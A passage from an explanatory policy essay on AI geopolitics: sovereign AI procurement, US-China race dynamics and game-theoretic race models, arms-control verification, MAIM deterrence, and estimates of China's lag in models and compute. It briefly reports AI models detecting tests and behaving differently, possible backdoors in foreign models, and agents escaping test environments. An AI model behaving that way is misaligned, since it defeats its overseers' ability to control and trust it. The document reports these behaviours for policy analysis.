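He suggests that European countries could share Mistral as their fallback. That would be a better use of the company than a hopeless attempt to catch up with OpenAI, though it would still need funding. If governments want a fallback, they can pay Mistral directly to keep a usable model ready and leave hospitals and businesses free to buy something better.

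The plan costs more than buying the cheapest model each month, so it matters whether a country needs the best one. Leicht thinks small differences in AI could decide which companies win, citing financial traders who spend heavily to gain microseconds, but most of the economy doesn't work like that. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen as one of the models behind its customer service agent because it is good, fast and cheap, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. Leicht's argument is stronger for security. If criminals have better AI than a bank and can use it to find flaws in the bank's software, the bank's losses could be enormous.

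### Use first, ownership second

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, focuses more on how countries use AI after they buy it. Song and colleagues argue that applications create most of the public value, so a country with good hospitals and health data may gain more by building medical software than by training a general model. They also want governments to secure access to frontier models, and they recommend small and open-weight models for local languages and needs.

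They divide a government's choices into control, steer and depend, and expect it to choose differently at each layer of the AI stack. It might control a secure data centre for its health service, use its buying power to steer the market for applications, and depend on foreign frontier models. They also distinguish between adopting a system whole, without being able to inspect or change it, and negotiating technology transfer or joint development, as Brazil does through research labs it shares with China.

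Many governments say they want sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run or govern without another state's permission. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) considers complete independence unrealistic and talks about "calibrating interdependence". Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) asks whether countries should buy, build or lease AI. In it, Landay compares changing a national AI supplier to changing cable companies, but says it is far harder.

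American companies are eager to sell to such governments. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) counted 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of ready-made data centres, which it calls AI factories. Such sales to governments reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. A country can own one of these data centres and run whatever it likes there, but its engineers will write software for Nvidia's chips, which may make it expensive to switch to another brand.

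OpenAI's offer is closer to a lease, because partner countries can adapt its models to local needs but cannot inspect them or keep a copy. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 agreements under the OpenAI for Countries programme as of June 2026. About half involve Stargate, the company's data centre project, and six cover only education. Iceland, which has a small language to preserve, traded high-quality data for access.

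These agreements have been less dependable than the word "sovereign" suggests. OpenAI shelved its British Stargate project on its own initiative. Britain's broader Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States, which Leicht thought came closest to what he wanted, has stalled. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), which compares AI with the history of oil, warns that companies selling sovereignty as a product may end up defining it.

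American officials also attach conditions. The United Arab Emirates got access to advanced American computing power by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China, according to Song and colleagues. Singapore deals with both the United States and China. A country with less to offer may not be allowed to, so it could lose an American contract by signing a cheap Chinese one.

### An ally's service, a rival's service and a rival's weights

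Suppose the Japanese tax authority wants AI to read letters from taxpayers. It could pay an American company, pay a Chinese company, or download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers. The last two options carry very different risks, though people often call both "using Chinese AI".

A government that buys from an American company is relying on an ally whose courts and press might expose misconduct. But it could still lose access, and the CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad. Cloud companies sell partial remedies. Microsoft lets customers keep the encryption keys to their data, and in France a company controlled by the defence firm Thales runs a cloud built on Google's technology, so the operator answers to French law. For the most sensitive work, a government can buy a system with no connection to the supplier's global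 network, although Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of these systems are.

If Japan used a Chinese company's own service, the taxpayers' letters would go to a supplier that answers to the Chinese government. That government could order the supplier to hand over the letters, or to stop serving Japan during a crisis over Taiwan. Japan would also help pay for the next Chinese model. A low price could hardly justify this for tax records, though it might for translating restaurant menus.

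Running the Chinese model in Tokyo removes most of these problems. The letters stay in Japan, DeepSeek earns nothing, and nobody in China can switch the model off. But its developers could still have trained it to mislead users or write insecure code in certain circumstances, and the tax authority would need its own experts to test and maintain it, as well as chips to run it. The best chips are American, so a government that runs a Chinese model at home may still depend on Washington for them.

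## The case for managing rival states' AI instead of outpacing it

Japan can refuse to buy Chinese AI, but it cannot stop China from having it, and the United States probably cannot either. People who want to manage rival states' AI expect several governments to have powerful systems, whoever builds them first. They look for ways to keep the rivalry from ending in a war or in AI that nobody controls. Many still want their own country to be ahead, but they don't think a lead is enough protection.

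### Three dangers of racing

In October 2026 Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argued in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country racing to superintelligence could be overtaken, trigger a war, or lose control of the AI.

The simplest danger is being overtaken. At most one country can win the race, and it might not be the United States. The authors doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, so they fear that the United States will provoke a race and then lose it.

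AI makes war more likely partly because its capabilities are hard to judge. Governments can count a rival's planes and missiles, but they often misjudge what an AI system can do, so two rivals could each believe they were stronger. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that was losing ground might automate its nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

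A government might also attack before its rival gained a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a leader starting a war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless software. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Even if he is right, leaders who mistakenly feared a first strike could still attack first.

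The third danger, which past arms races did not carry, is that the weapon itself might escape control. Developers train AI by rewarding the behavior they want, but this tells them little about why the AI behaves that way. Some models can detect tests and behave differently during them. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race would encourage secrecy and leave less time to solve these problems.

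This danger gives rivals a common interest that they lack in other contests. An American is no safer if a Chinese lab loses control of its AI than if an American lab does. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Advocates of managing rivals' AI want countries to share solutions to AI safety problems for the same reason.

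### When it pays to hold back

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, had already argued that racing is a bad choice even for a country that cares only about itself. They begin with their opponents' view, which they present as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both race than if neither does. They then change the payoffs in two steps. The table shows one country's payoffs, and only the order of the numbers matters.

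| View of the race | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Advocates of managing rival states' AI first assign a lower payoff to the outcome in which both countries race. Supporters of racing hope that technical research will make AI obey its developers, but an obedient AI could still help a dictator, and a rival could still start a war to prevent someone else from getting it. Racing also weakens the research, because if AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation. Even if they discover that a model is dangerous, the finding is of little use if competition keeps the company from stopping.

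The second step lowers the payoff from racing alone, because a rival that fell behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is only barely true. In the bottom row, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Racing never leaves it worse off and sometimes leaves it better off, so a country that is at all unsure about its rival should still race.

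Restraint needs a further advantage, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find one in the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research. Suppose these benefits raise the payoff from 3 to 4 when neither country races. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can then expect 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better if *p* is more than one half.

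The argument depends on trust and on whether a country can make its rival more likely to hold back. The paper argues that it can, because a government that races helps convince others that they must race too. It takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of what competition does to safety. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities matter:

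- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- Safety, *s*, is how many precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

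Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader has 0.9 and the follower 0.6, a gap of 0.3. If the leader took every precaution, its score would be −0.1, and the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.7. The leader therefore cuts its precautions until the follower would rather lose than take the risks needed to win. If the gap is *Δ*, this happens when

*s* = *Δ* / *e*

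With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower could then still win by cutting its own safety level below 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because the leader's victory is already worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the follower.

### Whether a lead buys safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic claim that a longer lead over China would give American developers time to make AI safe. The model supports this claim up to a point. With an enmity of 1, doubling the gap from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the leader's safety level, and a leader whose gap at least equals the enmity takes every precaution.

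But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but only the follower's limits the leader, because the leader has to be only as reckless as the follower forces it to be. American developers would therefore be safer if China had less to fear from an American victory. If chip controls widened the gap from 0.3 to 0.45 but also raised China's enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.5. By this reasoning, Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits makes a lead safer, and talk of unchallenged dominance makes it more dangerous.

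The relevant gap is also the one between the top two teams, whatever their nationality. If a second American company has a capability of 0.85, the leader is only 0.05 ahead, and with an enmity of 1 its safety level drops to 0.05, however far behind China is. American companies presumably mind each other's success less than they mind China's, which would make the drop smaller.

More competitors and more information both tend to increase the risk of disaster. If *µ* and *e* are both 1 and capabilities are public, the average chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If the two teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the chance falls to 50%. Governments that monitor each other's AI could therefore make a race more dangerous by learning how close their rivals are, unless the monitoring also helps them stop racing.

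The model leaves out how a team gets its lead and what happens along the way, including theft of AI models, bombing of data centres and treaties. It assumes that teams cannot learn how to make AI safer without slowing down, and it counts AI that a dictator fully controls as a success. It also caps enmity at 1, which excludes anyone who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Some Americans expressed roughly that preference during the Cold War with the slogan "Better dead than Red".

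Some of these omissions matter a lot to the claim that a lead improves safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and that the American government would want to use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want. In the model, the leader slows down as soon as its lead allows, but a real government might use the time to get further ahead.

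### Agreements, and how to check them

If reducing hostility can substitute for a longer lead, rivals have a reason to negotiate. They could agree not to build AI above some level of capability, or allow any level but require safety tests. Or they could agree only to share safety research and warn each other about accidents.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which lets each side check whether the other is complying, from enforcement, which penalizes cheating. In their table, enforcement lowers the payoff from racing while the other side does not. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline but concede that few concrete proposals are likely to be strong enough.

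Sceptics reply that nobody can verify such agreements, so the agreements restrain only the countries that keep them. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but to them a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. An American company that broke a treaty would also have to hide it from reporters, courts and its own employees, while a Chinese company would have less to fear from reporters and courts. And if cheating could bring a decisive strategic advantage, no ordinary sanction would deter it.

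This is a serious objection to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Even Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether governments could verify compliance with a ban or would accept the monitoring it required. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so an agreement that inspectors can check today might become impossible to check later.

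The objection is weaker against a temporary limit on the largest training runs. As long as frontier models need huge data centres, a government that cheated would have to hide an enormous number of chips and the electricity they use. The objection hardly applies to steps a country would want to take even if its rival cheated. For example, if the United States publishes a way to keep AI under control and China uses it, Americans are safer even without inspections in China.

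If the two governments agreed to report AI accidents, each would want to hear about the other's but might be embarrassed to admit its own. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular talks modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think such talks can survive bad relations if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both sides get something practical from them.

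### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this remarkable for the world's two leading AI powers and argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the 2024 talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like its climate talks with the United States, while the Americans treated them as a channel specifically for managing AI's risks.

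At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on AI between their governments, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, was unimpressed by the summit as a whole. It predicted in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that future meetings would limit risks and test commitments without resolving the main conflicts.

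Chinese and US officials discussed AI again during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the White House, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs on it, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Both governments then committed in writing to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The sentences from their announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* don't define an incident or commit either government to reporting one. China's foreign ministry added that the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to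 set up a new AI safety channel*, described the ministry's one-page statement as "light on details".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*.

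This promise is much less firm than the September ones. It appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China, in its account, said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

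How much the promise restrains either government would depend on the details. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets is "involved", and a government can decide for itself which actions are "major". An inspector also could not easily tell whether a drone needs human permission to fire, since a software update could remove the requirement overnight. The sceptics' objection therefore applies fully to this agreement. The best reason to expect both sides to keep it is that neither president has much to gain from letting a machine start a war.

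Each side has attributed the talks to the other's weakness. Bessent doubted that China would discuss safety if it were ahead in AI, and Anthropic likewise expects a large American lead to help. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Both explanations are self-serving, and two governments equally afraid of an accident might have behaved the same way.

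### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Talks between two governments leave out everyone else. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. Li told the city's annual AI conference that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies, and he offered to share Chinese technology, particularly with developing countries.

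The offer appeals to governments that have no hope of reaching the frontier and don't want to depend on the United States. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

An organisation like this could help its members adopt AI and agree on technical standards. It would do much less to make rival states' AI survivable, because most of its likely members have no frontier AI to restrain. Without the United States, it could not limit the companies closest to superintelligence. Americans who want dominance can also see it as China's version of the US AI exports programme, since countries that adopt Chinese systems and standards become China's customers as well as its partners. China can want both customers and cooperation, just as the United States sells AI to its allies while asking them to adopt its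 export controls.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that countries that cannot trust each other's promises might rely on threats. Schmidt and Wang had been prominent advocates of competing with China. Schmidt chaired the commission that told Americans to embrace the AI competition, and Wang bought the newspaper advertisement about winning "the AI War" weeks before the paper appeared.

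They feared that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals would find it "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs", as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. But they thought a race to build it would be "global Russian roulette". Their alternative is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres. No government would try to build it, because each would expect its rivals to respond this way.

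MAIM does not require anyone to trust a rival's promises, and threatening a project should cost much less than outbuilding it. If MAIM worked, it would also give researchers more time to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it deserves further study, particularly if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed imminent, but they raise several problems.

One problem with threatening to attack rivals' data centres is that the threat may weaken over time. Destroying a data centre does not erase a better algorithm that researchers elsewhere already know. There will also be fewer obvious targets as algorithms and chips improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites.

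The milder attacks may also stop working. Even in wartime, cyberattacks have seldom done severe damage to a chosen target, and a frontier project could use its own AI to find and fix weaknesses. If sabotage failed, only missiles would be left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden model there.

Deterrence also works only if every government involved knows about the threat. A government that regards superintelligence as science fiction won't expect an attack on its data centres and may go ahead with a project that its rival considers intolerable. Nuclear powers know what a nuclear weapon is, but under MAIM they would also have to agree on what level of AI capability is intolerable, and keep revising that limit as the technology improved.

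Some critics think MAIM's threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is too reckless to be believable, while others worry that someone would carry it out. Both can be right, because a country that thinks its rival is bluffing is more likely to do what the threat was meant to deter, and the rival must then back down or start a war. But a race without MAIM could also lead to nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell which is riskier.

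### Defence and resilience at home

A country can also make itself harder to hurt by fixing software flaws before attackers find them, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and planning how hospitals and power companies would keep working after an attack. These measures don't need China's consent, and they protect people from criminals and malfunctioning AI as well as from foreign governments. Bessent's work with American banks to patch weaknesses is a small example, and a country that buys its AI from abroad could do the same.

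Rendall and colleagues mention proposals to develop AI that helps defenders more than attackers, but they say researchers don't yet know whether or how this can be done. The answer may differ by threat. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a government that learns of a new virus has to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

Amodei objects that defenders need AI about as good as the attacker's. If he is right, resilience does not free a country from having to keep up. But the country may only need access to a comparable model, which an ally could supply, and some defences hardly depend on AI. A hospital with paper records and a spare generator can keep treating patients after even a sophisticated cyberattack.

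Defence can also frighten a rival. If AI helped the United States to build an impenetrable missile shield, China could no longer rely on its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Chinese leaders would then have a reason to act before the shield was finished. Vaccines and software patches carry much less of this risk, because making a country harder to infect or hack does not enable it to destroy others.

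## Whether there is a lasting lead, and whether China is seeking it

A country can patch its software and stockpile vaccines whether it is first in AI or fifth, but the two arguments for leading both depend on how long the lead lasts. Advocates of national dominance need it to last long enough to win the world's customers, while Amodei needs it to leave enough time for work on safety. Both also tend to assume that China is seeking the same lead.

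Estimates made during 2026 put China's best public models two to eight months behind America's, and gave the United States about nine times as much computing power for AI. The American lead looks easy to close when measured in months but very large when measured in computing power, so people can support almost any view of the race by choosing what to measure.

### Counting in months

A lag in months is the time since an American company first released a model as good as China's best. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it with an Artificial Analysis index designed to compare models from different years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, so the lag had grown to 93 days only because time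 had passed.

The American government estimated a much larger gap for an earlier model. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about two months behind.

CAISI borrows its method from school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability, *θ*, and each task as a question with a difficulty, *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

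*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and scales them so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, which made it about as good as GPT-5, a model OpenAI had released eight months earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points gives it roughly 12 times the odds of solving a given task.

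V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 got nearly equal scores on some tests and very different scores on others. On one mathematics contest, V4 Pro got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, and a test on which every model scores nearly 100% can't distinguish the best models from good ones. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the result, but it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them after seeing which ones favored American companies.

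Chinese models tend to lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found recent open-weight models from China four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag for a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3. In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Such results date quickly. According to The Next Web, K3.1 Pro scored 81% in October on a hacking test on which K3 had scored 33%, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from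 the newer model's training.

Some analysts give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. The 93-day gap is about 8% in Raschka's figures, where Kimi K3.1 Pro has 337 and the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, has 368.

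A single index can also suggest a trend that isn't there. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the falling line on one popular index and calculated that open-weight models would catch up on 3 December. He didn't believe it, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period. When that day came, Raschka found open-weight models three months behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using any fixed set of tests over several years, since "every benchmark is a product of a particular era".

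Nearly all these estimates compare public models, and most cover only open-weight ones. They leave out closed Chinese models and models that American companies have built but not released. If a company uses its unreleased models to do its research, those models matter more to the race than the ones it sells, and outsiders cannot measure them.

### Counting chips and money

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is the nine-to-one lead in compute. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that could do the same work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. The measure is rough because a chip with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data.

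Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment on the roofs to estimate how much power the computers could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, 286 megawatts in all, and three were already running. From Huawei's sales, they estimated that the site was using about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, with an uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000.

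SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, had about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. The gap has since widened, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the Tennessee site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents on 27 November, 18 times Horinger's total. Horinger has plenty of electricity, but a Huawei 910C is equivalent to only 0.76 of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 are each equivalent to about 2.5.

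Two data centres can't represent two countries, since several companies, including Anthropic, share Colossus 2, and a Chinese developer can use more than one data centre. But chip production is just as lopsided. Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). That matches the 4% that Anthropic cited in May.

The United States also invests more in AI than China does. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. The Chinese figure understates the country's spending, much of which comes from state funds and large companies' own budgets. But the national AI fund that China set up in January 2025 had only 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. The following month, Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion,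 on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Amazon planned to spend almost twice that in 2025 alone.

### Why nine times the chips buys only a few months

American compute is divided among several companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart but does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. His figures roughly follow a square-root rule, in which a lab needs four times the compute to work twice as fast. Companies also use a large share of their chips to serve customers, which does little to improve the next model.

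Chinese developers also build on American work. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States. A three-month lag could mean that Chinese labs are nearly as good as American ones, or that they are far behind but copy quickly, and the two cases call for different policies.

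Compute matters for using AI as well as for developing it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted in the spring that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but that the United States would still benefit from owning far more chips. In Parrack's example, China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States then has 8.5 units left for running AI and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Two countries with equally good models could therefore have very unequal numbers of AI workers.

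### If AI builds the next AI

Whether the lead lasts depends largely on whether AI can speed up its own development. Chris Brose's warning that a country might never catch up rests on the idea that it can, and the evidence for this idea is better than it was a year ago. The non-profit METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested.

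When progress speeds up, each month of lead means a larger gap in capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla found for closed models, the leader can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the leader can handle tasks 2.3 times as long with the same 4.4-month lead.

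A lead that compounds should also grow in months once the leader has more compute to run its AI researchers. Parrack estimates that an American lab does research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one. Each month, the American lab therefore gains 0.9 months of work at the Chinese pace. It can do that work in about half a month, so the Chinese lag should grow by about half a month every month, or nearly six months a year.

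It hasn't done so yet. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Copying could explain this, or compute may matter less than Parrack estimates. Another explanation, for believers in self-improvement, is that AI has only recently begun to do a large share of the research, so the effect would hardly show in models already released.

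Automated research can also slow the leader down. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, after its agents escaped their test environments. A Chinese researcher with access to an American model can use it to design the next Chinese one. An American company can prevent this only by keeping its best models to itself, but it would then give up its customers worldwide, and David Sacks counts having those customers as winning the race.

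### If the gains come from spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who criticised Anthropic's 2028 paper, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the biggest gains from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, go to the country that spreads it through the most industries. He thinks most people wrongly assume that a country gains power by inventing something, dominating the new industry and growing rich on the profits.

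Before the First World War, Germany dominated the new chemical industry and had many of the world's best scientists, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used to make products from sewing machines to cars. They could do this because American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. But American businesses used computers more widely and had more software engineers to help.

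Ding also explains Britain's industrial revolution this way, giving most of the credit to skilled mechanics. In each case the gains took decades. Factories could buy electric power in the 1880s, for example, but productivity in American manufacturing did not rise sharply until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around small electric motors.

Ding's theory rests on three industrial revolutions, which is a small sample, and historians can usually find an explanation for an outcome they already know. Unlike a machine tool, AI can also do some of the engineering needed to install it. If a company can ask an AI agent to reorganise its software, it needs fewer of the engineers on whom the theory depends. But a hospital still has to change its procedures, retrain its nurses and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a better model does little to speed this up.

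Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, also argued in "The Myth of the AI Race" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026) that neither the United States nor China can achieve true technological dominance. This fits the measurements, which put the United States far ahead in chips but only slightly ahead in models.

The two theories lead to different expectations for the end of 2028.

| What to watch | If AI improves AI | If diffusion decides |
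|---|---|---|
| China's lag in models | Grows past a year unless China gets more compute or copies faster | Stays at some months, with little effect on national power |
| Where gains appear | In AI labs, then quickly in science and weapons | Slowly, in organisations that have retrained staff and changed how they work |
| Which country is ahead | The one with the most compute for research | Still undecided, because most of the adoption lies ahead |

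Both views could be partly right. AI might improve very fast in the laboratory and still take twenty years to transform construction or local government. The leading country would then have a brief but dangerous advantage in fields such as hacking, and a much smaller one elsewhere.

### What China is trying to do

Some of China's leading AI developers want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said so in interviews before his company became famous. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and said the final goal was superintelligence.

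The Chinese state also appears interested in general AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing it, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, mentions exploring ways to do so. But the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or just AI with many uses, such as a chatbot, so American readers who expect a race to superintelligence may read one into the translation.

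China's official targets are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council set targets under the AI+ programme for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. When Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he stressed self-reliance and practical applications. These priorities seem much closer to Ding's theory than to Brose's.

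The best evidence that the Chinese government is not racing to superintelligence is that it has turned away American chips. In September 2025 its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to the *Financial Times*. A government that expected the next two years to settle the balance of power would take every chip it could get. The decision makes more sense if China expects a long competition and wants its own suppliers to grow.

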